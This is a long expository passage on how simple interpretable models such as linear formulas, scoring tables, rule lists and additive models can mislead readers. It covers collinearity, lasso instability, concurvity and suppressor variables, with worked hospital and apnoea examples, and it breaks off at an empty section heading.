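# How simple transparent models can still mislead their readers

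## What is a simple transparent model supposed to show its reader?

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a forecast, such as the chance of a stroke. In a simple transparent model, readers can see the whole formula, tree or list of rules, and its makers intend them to read it directly. The opposite is a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

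Simple transparent models are older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points table for predicting which prisoners would break the terms of their release, with points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such tables date back at least that far and that physicians have since developed hundreds of them. Credit scoring also uses simple formulas. Zachary Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American company FICO builds its scores with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

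A simple transparent model is attractive because its readers, such as doctors or refused borrowers, can check it themselves. But a reader who can see every part of the model can still form false beliefs, mostly about patients or borrowers rather than about the model. How these beliefs form depends on what the parts are.

### The kinds of model

Each input to a model is a feature. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients will be back soon, and records their age, their admissions in the past year and whether they live alone. A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight (statisticians say coefficient), and adds up the results. With invented numbers:

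predicted days in hospital next year = 1 + 0.05 × age + 2 × admissions

The formula predicts 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 days for a 60-year-old with two admissions. As Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) stress in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, a formula is linear only relative to the features chosen as its inputs. If the hospital replaces age with age squared, the prediction no longer follows a straight line as age increases, but the formula is still a linear model.

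For a yes-or-no outcome, such as return within a month, a plain sum could fall below 0 or above 1, where no probability lies. A *logistic model* therefore treats the sum as the log-odds. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds of return = −3 + 0.02 × age + 0.5 × admissions

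For the same 60-year-old, the sum is −0.8, which means odds of about 0.45 and a probability of 31%. One more admission adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The probability rises by a smaller factor, from 31% to 43% for this patient and from 5% to 8% for a patient who starts at 5%. Specialists also confuse the two. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, describes the multiplier as a change in "relative risk", which is strictly a ratio of probabilities, not odds.

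A *scoring system* is a linear model with a few small whole-number weights, so people can add up the points without a computer. The hospital might give 2 points for two or more admissions, 1 point for being 70 or over and 1 point for living alone, and flag anyone with at least 3 points. Some scoring systems come with a table that converts each total into a probability.

The next three kinds use conditions instead of sums. A *decision tree* is a branching series of questions. In this example, the first question is whether the patient has had two or more admissions. If not, the tree predicts no return. If so, the next question is whether the patient is 70 or over, and the tree predicts a return for those who are and no return for those who are not. Each end point is called a leaf, and this tree has three.

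A *rule list* is a sequence of rules joined by "else if", so each rule applies only if no earlier rule matched. One example is "if the patient has had three or more admissions, predict a return; else if the patient is under 50, predict no return; else predict a return". This list predicts a return for a 45-year-old with four admissions, although the second rule, read alone, suggests the opposite. In a *rule set*, each rule applies independently, and one match is enough. An example is "predict a return if the patient has had three or more admissions, or if the patient is over 80 and lives alone".

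These forms can be converted into one another. Writing out each path from the top of a tree to a leaf turns the tree into a rule list, and any tree or rule list has an equivalent rule set, as Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) note in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*. Conversion leaves the prediction for every patient unchanged but gives the reader a different text to work through.

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve. The log-odds of return might be −2, plus a value the reader looks up on a curve for age (flat until 60, then climbing), plus another from a curve for admissions. The explainable boosting machine, a modern kind of GAM, can also add terms for pairs of features. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that every scoring system is a linear model, and every linear model is a GAM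 whose curves are straight lines.

One more term applies to all of them. Sparsity is the use of few features, weights, leaves or rules, and many algorithms now build it in. They look for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is a price that the user sets. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule gets in only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. A feature that would remove half a point stays out.

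### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin, the best-known advocate of simple transparent models for high-stakes decisions, objects to developers training a black box and then building a second model to explain its behaviour, which is called a post-hoc explanation. She argues that the second model cannot match the first everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, and its users cannot tell which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the calculation the computer actually performs.

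Her other main claim is that this need not reduce accuracy when the data are structured, with each feature meaningful on its own. The leading example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest and that requires more than 130 inputs. The CORELS algorithm, which searches for the best short rule list, produced three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On the Broward data, these rules and COMPAS have similar rates of false alarms and misses.

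A short model also leaves less room for clerical error. Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain a mistake. If the formula were published, judges could also quickly see that the COMPAS score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many of them do not know this.

Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain, so no all-purpose definition can exist. She calls sparsity a useful measure only "often", and only for structured data, because people can keep about seven things in mind at once. (Sparsity makes no sense as a measure for photographs, since a classifier that used five pixels would be sparse but uninformative.) Rudin and colleagues add that more sparsity does not always mean more interpretability, even for loans, where a lender may prefer several small models, such as one for length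 of credit and another for past defaults, that feed into a larger one. They also say that an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and that people may decide not to.

Philosophical critics dispute that any model is interpretable in itself. A more practical problem is that "transparent" has several meanings, and a model can be transparent in one sense but not in another.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

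Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote his essay because papers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word. He separates three senses in which a model can be transparent.

Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the inputs and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton suggests two versions of this test for trees, one for the whole tree and one for the path a single patient takes through it, because the tree may be enormous while each path is short. A nurse might easily follow one patient's path without knowing what the tree does with other patients.

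Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. An input such as "admissions in the past year" has one, but a feature that combines and rescales six laboratory readings probably does not, even if the model's formula is short.

Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks. This is the sense in which Lipton finds the superiority of linear models uncontroversial, and it is probably the one that matters least to a patient or a defendant. (Rudin notes an exception even here: with highly correlated features, basic least squares can yield very different linear models with exactly the same performance.)

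Linear models have no fixed advantage in the other two senses, simulatability and decomposability. A linear model with thousands of features is no longer simulatable, and one with heavily engineered features is no longer decomposable. Both problems tend to appear when the model has to compete on accuracy. Lipton cites his own work on clinical records, where linear models came close to a neural network only after the features had been so heavily engineered by hand that they lost their plain meaning. He concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network may be more transparent than a sufficiently deep tree.

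He also warns about weights that do look intuitive. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Someone who sees a positive weight there has read the formula correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that the vaccine gives people flu.

### Four conclusions a reader may draw

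Rudin distinguishes understanding how a model works from explaining how the world works. Readers easily mistake the first for the second, for example when they read a small scoring system that Rudin and colleagues reproduce. It is for deciding whom to send for tests for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. A patient with a score above 1 screens positive.

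| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A reader can use this table to work out what the model will output. A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 25 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and screens positive; without the hypertension she scores −2 and does not. The reader can also prove general facts about the model, such as that every man of 60 or over screens positive whatever his weight. With fifty rows, or with weights like 53.2 and −61.8, such proofs would still exist but few people would carry them out. Whether readers of a simple model predict its outputs better is a question for experiments. So the formula settles at most this first kind of conclusion, which is about the model itself.

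Many readers will also draw conclusions about which features carry information on the outcome. Hypertension earns 4 points and a body mass index of 30 earns 2, so hypertension looks like the better sign of apnoea. Smoking has no row, so it looks irrelevant. These readers have moved from describing the table to making claims about patients. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) documents the same shift in business research, where statements about how a prediction varies with a feature become, usually without notice, statements about how the outcome varies with it. That paper deals with post-hoc explanations of black boxes, but readers can make the same mistake with an open formula.

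A missing row is weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter. Smoking may be missing because nobody recorded it, or because its contribution was slightly smaller than the penalty λ. Rounding weights to whole numbers can also remove rows. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a model with two weights above 5 and many of 0.31 or less. Rounding sets the small weights to zero, although those features may together have mattered a good deal.

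Conclusions of this second kind can be sound, given the right support. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon, and they illustrate the latter with grades from Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20:

predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

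The 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from 0.63 to 0.91. If the relationship really is a straight line and the errors behave as the method assumes, a researcher can conclude that the two grades are related among students like these. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, which the formula doesn't show and good predictions don't establish. Lin and colleagues point out that a model learns the average outcome among cases with the same recorded features, not the rule by which a patient's true state produces the outcome. A linear formula can therefore predict well even when the underlying mechanism is far from linear, and the averages can change when a hospital buys a new measuring device.

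A third conclusion is about what would happen if someone changed a feature. If the woman of 65 lowers her blood pressure enough to lose the diagnosis, her score falls by 4 and she no longer screens positive. Her apnoea may not improve, though, since it might be what raised her blood pressure in the first place. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021) describe the same structure in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" by Leo Breiman*. When the outcome causes the feature, a model may predict the outcome from the feature very well, but a causal reading of the feature's weight is always wrong. They add that people can misread causes into any predictive model, simple or complex.

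Reading the table more carefully could not help either. A world in which hypertension contributes to apnoea and one in which apnoea causes hypertension could produce the same patient records, and therefore the same table of points. Rudin accepts this for her own examples, writing that the importance of a feature in a purely predictive model of re-arrest does not reflect a causal relationship with the outcome. The magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the simpler example of an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may learn to call every orange object a basketball, and a complete and accurate description of that rule would not help a reader understand what a basketball is.

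Finally, a reader may conclude that the model treats groups fairly or unfairly. Anyone can see the deduction of 6 points for women, as they could see Burgess's points for recent immigrants, and Rudin is right that people can detect and debate such scoring far more easily than a bias inside a black box. But they need facts from outside the table to judge whether the deduction is fair. It could be −6 because apnoea is much rarer in women, in which case it may be reasonable. It could also be −6 because doctors tended to overlook apnoea in women, so the records show too few cases among them, and the deduction would then perpetuate that neglect. Deleting the row would not settle whether the model is fair, because other features may differ between the sexes, just as age and criminal history correlate with race in all the re-arrest data that Rudin has worked with.

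## Why do the weights of correlated features change from sample to sample?

A reader who concludes from the apnoea table that hypertension is a better sign of apnoea than a high body mass index assumes that a different set of patients would have produced roughly the same points. That assumption is often safe for largely unrelated features but can be badly wrong for correlated ones, and the table looks the same in both cases.

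A published formula is fixed, but the same method could have produced a different one from another sample of the same population. Readers who want to learn about patients, not just the formula, need to know how much the formula could have differed.

### What a weight measures when features overlap

Suppose the hospital predicts how much care patients will need next year from two features, their admissions in the past year and the nights they spent in hospital. The weight on admissions seems to describe admissions. If the hospital fits the model by least squares, the standard method, which minimises the sum of squared errors, the weight describes something narrower. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after three economists, states exactly what. An analyst can obtain the same weight in three steps:

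1. Predict each patient's admissions from their nights with a linear formula.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual number, which leaves the patient's surplus admissions (negative for some patients).
3. Fit a line that predicts the need for care from the surplus alone. Its slope is exactly the weight on admissions in the full model.

So the weight compares patients who spent the same number of nights in hospital, some in many short stays and others in a few long ones. Similarly, regressions of house prices sometimes give the number of bedrooms a negative weight, because more bedrooms in the same floor area mean smaller bedrooms. A weight like that may surprise people and still be stable from sample to sample.

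The instability comes from the second step. If nights predict admissions almost perfectly, there is hardly any surplus left from which to estimate a slope. Let R² be the share of a feature's variance that the best linear formula in the other features accounts for. Then

variance of the weight = σ² / (n × variance of the feature) × 1 / (1 − R²)

where n is the number of cases and σ² is the variance of the noise, the part of the outcome that the features leave unexplained. The square root of the weight's variance is its standard error, which is roughly how far an estimated weight tends to fall from the true one.

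The last factor, 1 / (1 − R²), is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 for a feature that is uncorrelated with the others, 10 when R² is 0.9 and 100 when R² is 0.99. Strong linear correlation among features is called collinearity, and analysts commonly take an inflation factor above 10 (some prefer 5) as a warning. This rule of thumb is crude because the inflation factor is only one part of the formula, and a weight with a large one can still have a small standard error if there are enough cases.

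### Two samples, two stories

In a numerical version of the example, both features are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both true weights are 0.3, the noise has standard deviation 1, and each sample contains 200 patients.

| Correlation of the two features | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of each weight | Samples in which a given weight is negative | Standard error of the sum of the weights |
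|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | almost none | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.08 | almost none | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.16 | 3% | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.50 | 27% | 0.07 |

Moderate correlation does little harm here. At a correlation of 0.99, however, only 2% of the variation in admissions is independent of nights, so the 200 patients provide about as much information about each weight as 4 patients would if the features were uncorrelated. Each weight is negative in roughly a quarter of samples, and the two are almost never negative together because their sum stays close to 0.6. So in more than half of all samples, the formula makes one feature seem to count against needing care, although both true weights are positive and equal.

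One sample might give weights of −0.2 for admissions and 0.8 for nights, and another might give 0.7 and −0.1. A doctor who correctly reads the first formula may decide that long stays are the danger sign and that frequent admissions are, if anything, reassuring. A colleague who correctly reads the second formula would decide the opposite.

The two formulas make nearly the same predictions. For a patient one standard deviation above average on both features, both correctly predict 0.6. If the patient's nights are only 0.9 standard deviations above average, they predict 0.52 and 0.61, and the correct value is 0.57. Across patients like those in the sample, errors in the weights add only about 0.01 to the average squared error, whatever the correlation, while the noise adds 1. Testing the model on new patients from the same hospital would therefore not reveal that its weights are unreliable.

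This holds only while the features keep moving together. Suppose the hospital starts discharging people early, and a patient is one standard deviation above average in admissions and one below in nights. The first formula predicts −1.0 and the second predicts 0.8, but the correct value is 0.

### How the lasso hides the instability

Many developers never see these odd signs, because they use a method that drops features. The best known is the lasso, which picks the weights that minimise

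mean squared error + λ × sum of the absolute values of the weights

and typically sets many of them to exactly zero. If two features are identical, weights of 0.6 and 0, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0 and 0.6 give the same predictions and incur the same penalty, so the lasso has no reason to prefer any of them. If the features are near-duplicates, small accidents of the sample decide. At λ = 0.2, the lasso replaces the first sample's weights of −0.2 and 0.8 with 0 and 0.5, and the second sample's 0.7 and −0.1 with 0.5 and 0. Over many samples it drops one of the two features about six times in ten, and each is equally likely to go.

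The least-squares formula's negative weight on nights in hospital is strange enough to make a clinician ask questions. The lasso's formula has one feature with a sensible positive weight, so nothing in it looks suspicious. The same thing happens when an analyst deletes nights by hand to get rid of the collinearity. The weight on admissions rises to about 0.6 and its standard error falls to 0.07. That weight now stands for both features, although the smaller standard error makes it look precise.

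The economists Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, showed how much the weights can change in real data. They took 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey and used 150 variables, such as the number of rooms and the floor area, to predict the logarithm of each home's value. They chose λ on a random tenth of the data, then randomly divided all the homes into ten parts of about 5,000. They fitted a lasso to each part with the same λ and plotted which variables received a non-zero weight.

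Each fit left more than half of the variables unused, but the unused ones differed from part to part, with few stable patterns. The models predicted roughly the same share of the variation in house value each time. The parts were random, so differences between housing markets cannot explain the changes, and neither can the penalty, because λ was fixed. Mullainathan and Spiess's explanation is that variables such as the number of rooms and floor area can stand in for each other.

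One study's main model for predicting home values, a lasso fitted to 10,000 homes, did not use the number of dining rooms. It predicted fairly well, accounting for 43% of the variation in value among homes it had not been trained on, against 42% for least squares with every variable and 46% for a random forest, a black box that averages hundreds of trees. A lasso fitted to other homes from the same survey might well have included dining rooms, so their absence from this model doesn't show that they have little to do with a home's value.

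The plot shows only whether a variable received a weight, not how large the weight was, so some of the changes probably involve variables that barely affected the predictions. Still, theory suggests that the problem is general. Proofs that the lasso finds the right variables require that few variables matter and that the irrelevant ones are not even moderately related to the relevant ones. Mullainathan and Spiess consider these conditions unrealistic for housing data. They also often add redundant features on purpose, such as the census region alongside the state, because a penalised model can predict better with them. Developers who care only about accuracy therefore have a reason to add overlapping features, which make the weights harder to interpret.

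### Concurvity, the same problem with curves

The curves of a generalized additive model (GAM) can be just as arbitrary as the weights of a linear model. The cause is concurvity, which means that the features become linearly dependent once suitable curves have transformed them. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, call it perfect when there are a constant c and curves g₁ to gₚ, not all zero, such that

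c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

for every case in the data. Anyone can then add any multiple of these curves to the model's own without altering a single prediction on those data, although the plots that readers look at may change completely. *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017) cites the converse, which Buja and colleagues established in 1989: if there is no concurvity, the curves of a classical additive model are unique.

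A table of correlations may not reveal the problem. Suppose one feature is how far a patient's temperature is above or below normal, and another is the size of that deviation regardless of direction. If highs and lows are equally common, the correlation between the two is zero. If risk depends on the size of the deviation, a GAM can express this with a V-shaped curve for the first feature, a straight line for the second, or some of each. Siems and colleagues trained a neural additive model, a GAM whose curves are small neural networks, on artificial data with this structure. The outputs of the two curves had a correlation of 0.92, so the model had split the same effect between the two features.

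They also give an example from forecasting, where a model adds a daily pattern to a weekly one. If the weekly curve is flexible enough, it can also contain a daily rhythm. With 400 wave terms for each pattern, the model fitted well, but the two curves had rapid oscillations that cancelled out, so nobody could read the daily pattern from the daily curve. The software's default settings, with 6 terms for the day and 3 for the week, prevent the overlap but fit the data worse.

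Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, tested what happens when a feature is replaced with a closely related one. They simulated seven features and an outcome that depended directly on only the first, fifth and sixth. The fifth was the square of the third plus a little noise. Neural additive models had an average error of 0.528 with the correct three features and 0.539 with the third in place of the fifth, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Someone shown only the second set of curves would see a strong effect of the third feature and no sign of the fifth.

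Concurvity, like collinearity, is hard to detect from a model's accuracy. In a simulation with seven fitting methods, *Penalized Likelihood and Bayesian Function Selection in Regression Models* (2013) found that estimates of the average outcome stayed fairly accurate as concurvity rose, and only one method got noticeably worse.

Siems and colleagues propose a penalty on the correlations between the transformed features. In their toy examples, a moderate penalty removed most of the measured concurvity with little loss of accuracy. When two features were correlated at 0.9 and only one had produced the outcome, the penalised model usually relied on the right one. If the two features were identical, the one it used depended on the random starting point of the training.

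Zhang and colleagues object that a single set of curves therefore does not give full insight into the data. They add that the penalty removes only linear correlation, so the curves can still depend on each other in other ways. Their demonstration of this second point is less convincing, because the true function contains an interaction between two features, which no sum of single-feature curves can properly represent.

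### Remedies and what they cost

Ridge regression, an older method related to the lasso, penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is smaller when near-duplicates share the weight than when one gets all of it, because 0.3² + 0.3² is less than 0.6² + 0². In the hospital example at a correlation of 0.99, adding 0.1 × the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error gives weights that average 0.29, with a standard error of only 0.06, and almost none are negative.

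But the penalty favours equal weights even when the true weights are unequal. If the true weights were 0.6 for admissions and 0 for nights, the same ridge regression would return about 0.31 and 0.26 on average, with little change from sample to sample. A reader who took this stability as a sign that the weights were correct would be wrong about both features.

Grouping correlated features avoids this mistake. The data determine the sum of the two weights well, so the hospital could merge admissions and nights into one index of past hospital use and report a single weight for it. The drawback is that a single weight can't show which of the two matters, and an index of a dozen features may have no plain meaning. Grouping is an established practice in genetics, where many genes are active together. *Increasing stability and interpretability of gene expression signatures* (2010) describes a procedure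 that selects groups of genes using a graph of the links between them.

That procedure builds on stability selection, which runs the lasso on many random subsamples and keeps the features it selects often enough. This works well against ordinary noise, but near-duplicate features "split the vote", a phrase that *Cluster Stability Selection* (Faletto and Bien, 2022) quotes from earlier statisticians. The paper analyses a case with two highly correlated features of equal importance and a third, weaker feature. As the sample grows, the lasso selects each of the strong features in about half of the subsamples and the weak one in nearly all of them, so stability selection with a 60% threshold would discard the two best features and keep the worst. Faletto and Bien's solution is to count selections for each cluster of correlated features, which again means not distinguishing between its members.

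Statisticians are still working on the problem. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) proposes transforming the features into uncorrelated columns before selection, and proves that this makes selection more stable in Faletto and Bien's three-feature case. In *A Stable Lasso*, Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025) instead make the penalty depend on a feature's place in a ranking of predictive power that takes correlation into account. They report more stable selections from the lasso and several related methods.

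Both may well help an analyst who needs a repeatable shortlist, for instance of genes to study in the laboratory, but they help a reader of the finished model less. If two features carry almost the same information, a procedure with a consistent tie-breaking rule can always pick the first, even though the data contain almost no evidence that it matters more.

Printing the uncertainty next to the weights may be the most honest remedy. In the first hospital sample, the 95% intervals would run from about −1.2 to 0.8 for admissions and from −0.2 to 1.8 for nights, which should stop anyone from ranking the two. But both intervals include zero, so a reader may wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. An interval for the sum of the two weights, from about 0.46 to 0.74, would prevent that mistake, but someone has to think to report it.

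Intervals are also hardest to get for the models that look simplest. After a lasso has selected the features, the usual standard error formula no longer applies because it ignores the selection. Mullainathan and Spiess give standard errors for their models' accuracy but warn that these leave out how much the fitted models themselves could have varied. Points tables rarely come with intervals for the points.

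Only new data can add information; none of these methods does. If the hospital collected more patients like those it already has, at a correlation of 0.99 it would need about 10,000 to estimate each weight as precisely as it could with 200 if the features were uncorrelated. It would do better to look for patients whose admissions and nights don't follow the usual pattern, such as those with many one-night stays.

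### When the instability does not matter

Unstable weights are mostly harmless if people use only the predictions. A hospital that needs to know how many beds to prepare can use either of the two formulas above, as long as admissions and nights remain correlated. Zhang and colleagues similarly think that predictable behavior may be enough when a model is used to automate a decision, but they consider a single set of features unsafe for learning about the data, however low its error.

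Few organisations that choose a readable model use it only for forecasting, since they usually choose it so that somebody will read it. If a hospital refits its formula every year, the weight on admissions may go from −0.2 to 0.7 while the forecasts stay as good as before. Staff who compare the two versions could easily conclude that the patients have changed and reorganise a ward in response.

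## Can a feature that says nothing about the outcome get a large weight?

It can, and more data won't prevent it. The weights on admissions and nights in hospital were unreliable because 200 patients were too few to separate the two features. But a feature with no connection to the outcome can have a weight that is exactly right and holds up in every new sample.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a very simple example. One sensor on a patient's head records a brain signal that researchers want to measure, but it also picks up the heartbeat. Another sensor records only the heartbeat. With s for the signal and d for the disturbance,

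x1 = s + d

x2 = d

outcome = s

The best model is x1 − x2, which equals s + d − d = s and makes no errors. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x2 counts as much as x1, although the heartbeat it records is unrelated to the signal. A researcher who used the weights to locate the signal would wrongly place it at both sensors. As Haufe and colleagues point out, two non-zero weights show only that the signal is present in at least one of the sensors.

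A feature like x2, which is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable. Its weight can be the largest in the model. In another of their examples, the informative channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and the uninformative one has practically none. The best combination of the two reaches 0.92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

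The usual safeguards don't catch this. As the sample grows, the confidence interval for the weight on x2 shrinks around −1, so the weight looks more trustworthy. A sparsity penalty may not remove x2 either. If s and d both have variance 1, the lasso at λ = 0.2 gives weights of 0.8 and −0.7. It drops x2 only once λ reaches 2/3, and by then the weight on x1 has fallen to 1/3.

### Blood pressure, age and breakfast

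Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age in healthy people too, so a model needs to know a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy people have an average blood pressure of 100 + 0.5 × age and that the disease adds 20. A good model would then calculate

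excess = blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

and flag anyone whose excess is above 10. A reading of 140 is 25 too high for a 30-year-old but normal for an 80-year-old. A reader who sees the negative weight on age may conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease, although it is equally common at every age.

The weight reflects a real pattern. Among patients with the same blood pressure, older ones are less likely to be ill, because age explains more of their reading. Readers misinterpret the weight if they forget that it compares patients with the same blood pressure.

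How strong this effect can be is clear from a simulation by Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring their blood glucose, but they have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, breakfast contains 60 grams of carbohydrate on average, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 if diabetic + noise

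where the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The best possible model follows from these assumptions, and it is a logistic model:

log-odds of diabetes = −43.73 + 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate

For a patient with a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is 96% after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrate and 3% after one with 60 grams. Without a glucose reading, the probability is 15% regardless of what the patient ate for breakfast.

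Hardly anyone would conclude from this formula that a large breakfast prevents diabetes, because most people know that food raises blood glucose. Martin and Haufe stress that this knowledge comes from outside the data. Readers of a model built on a few hundred unfamiliar genes would have no similar knowledge to keep them from making this kind of mistake.

### The activation pattern

Haufe and his co-authors proposed a correction in their 2013 paper. A predictive model calculates the outcome from the features, which they call a backward model. They convert it into a forward model, which describes how the predicted outcome shows up in each feature. For a model with output f(x), the result for feature j is

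activation pattern = Cov(x_j, f(x)) / Var(f(x))

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and Var is the variance. Many papers leave out the division, which only changes the scale.

In the heartbeat example, the output is s. The first feature, x1, is s + d, and its covariance with s is the variance of s, so x1 gets 1. The second, x2, is d, and its covariance with s is zero, so x2 gets 0. Age also gets 0 in the blood pressure example, because the average excess is the same in older and younger patients.

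The calculation uses the model's output, not the actual outcome. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* stresses this difference when applying the correction to a model that predicts people's age from brain connections. If the model predicts badly, its activation pattern may therefore reveal little about the outcome.

The pattern also helps with near-duplicate features, such as admissions and nights in hospital. Their weights differed greatly between the two samples of patients, but each feature's covariance with the model's output is about 0.6 in both samples, so the two doctors would no longer disagree. However, both covariances would also be about 0.6 if the true weights were 0.6 for admissions and 0 for nights, because patients with many admissions also have many nights in hospital. The pattern therefore identifies features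 that rise and fall with the prediction, including some that the model could do without.

The covariances cannot replace the formula either. Someone who saw the 0 for x2 and deleted that sensor would lose half of the model's accuracy, even after refitting the weight on x1. The covariance for x2 is exactly zero only if the model removes all of the heartbeat. With the lasso's weights of 0.8 and −0.7, the output is 0.8s + 0.1d, so a little of the heartbeat remains and the covariances are 0.9 and 0.1.

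A more serious limitation is that activation patterns miss features that are informative only together. Suppose the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two coins lands heads. Neither coin helps predict the outcome alone, but together they determine it. A perfect model's activation pattern would be zero for both coins. Martin and Haufe accept that this makes scoring features one at a time inadequate. Their alternative accounts for combinations of features and gives breakfast no importance, but the analyst must supply a diagram of which features cause which, and data alone is not always enough to draw one.

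### Do other importance scores avoid the problem?

Analysts often use a separate importance score instead of the weights. Most of these scores come from research on black-box models, but analysts can calculate them for simple models too.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested many explanation methods on artificial images. They built each image from a pattern that depended on its class, a distracting pattern unrelated to the class, and noise, so they knew which pixels were related to the class. They then trained linear classifiers and checked which pixels each method marked as important. Most methods could not distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

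The paper also describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who sees that the model uses sex may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. Wilming and colleagues write that such examples "refute" the widely accepted notion that linear models are easy to interpret. That is too strong, because the examples show only that a feature's weight doesn't by itself support a claim about the outcome. Anyone can still work out what x1 − x2 will predict, which is the simulatability that advocates of simple models value.

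*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study, used algebra instead of simulations. One feature contains the class signal plus noise, and the other contains only noise. If the two noises have correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, respectively, the best weight on the uninformative feature is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight on the informative one. Any nonzero correlation therefore gives the uninformative feature a weight, and this weight is the larger of the two in absolute value if that feature's noise is small enough.

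Most of the methods in the analysis credited the uninformative feature, while the activation pattern gave it zero. One that failed is permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. Another is the partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each value of a feature. The heartbeat example, with both variances equal to 1, shows how the results can differ:

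| Measure | x1 (signal and heartbeat) | x2 (heartbeat only) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Slope of the partial dependence plot | 1 | −1 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Covariance with the outcome | 1 | 0 |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 |

*Explainable AI needs formalization*, first presented in 2024, draws a general lesson from these results. Developers usually invent an explanation method first and look for uses afterwards, so nobody can say whether a given explanation is correct. Haufe and colleagues want developers to start with the question a particular user needs to answer, define a correct answer mathematically, and test the method on data where the answer is known. One of their criteria is the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives importance only to features associated with the outcome. They consider this property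 necessary for most uses of explanations but not sufficient.

The original activation pattern works only for linear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend it to non-linear models with PatternLocal, described in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. To explain a single prediction, PatternLocal fits a linear formula that approximates the model for similar cases, then uses nearby training data to compute that formula's activation pattern. They tested it on neural networks that classified images of small block shapes against a noisy background. It clearly outperformed the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks. However, when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, two simple edge-detection filters did as well or better, even though they don't use the model at all.

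These results may also be better than users would get in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method so that its explanations came as close as possible to the known correct answer, which users of real data do not have. They also say that PatternLocal can still mark the wrong features as important and that its output is suggestive rather than definitive.

### Suppressors in curves and trees

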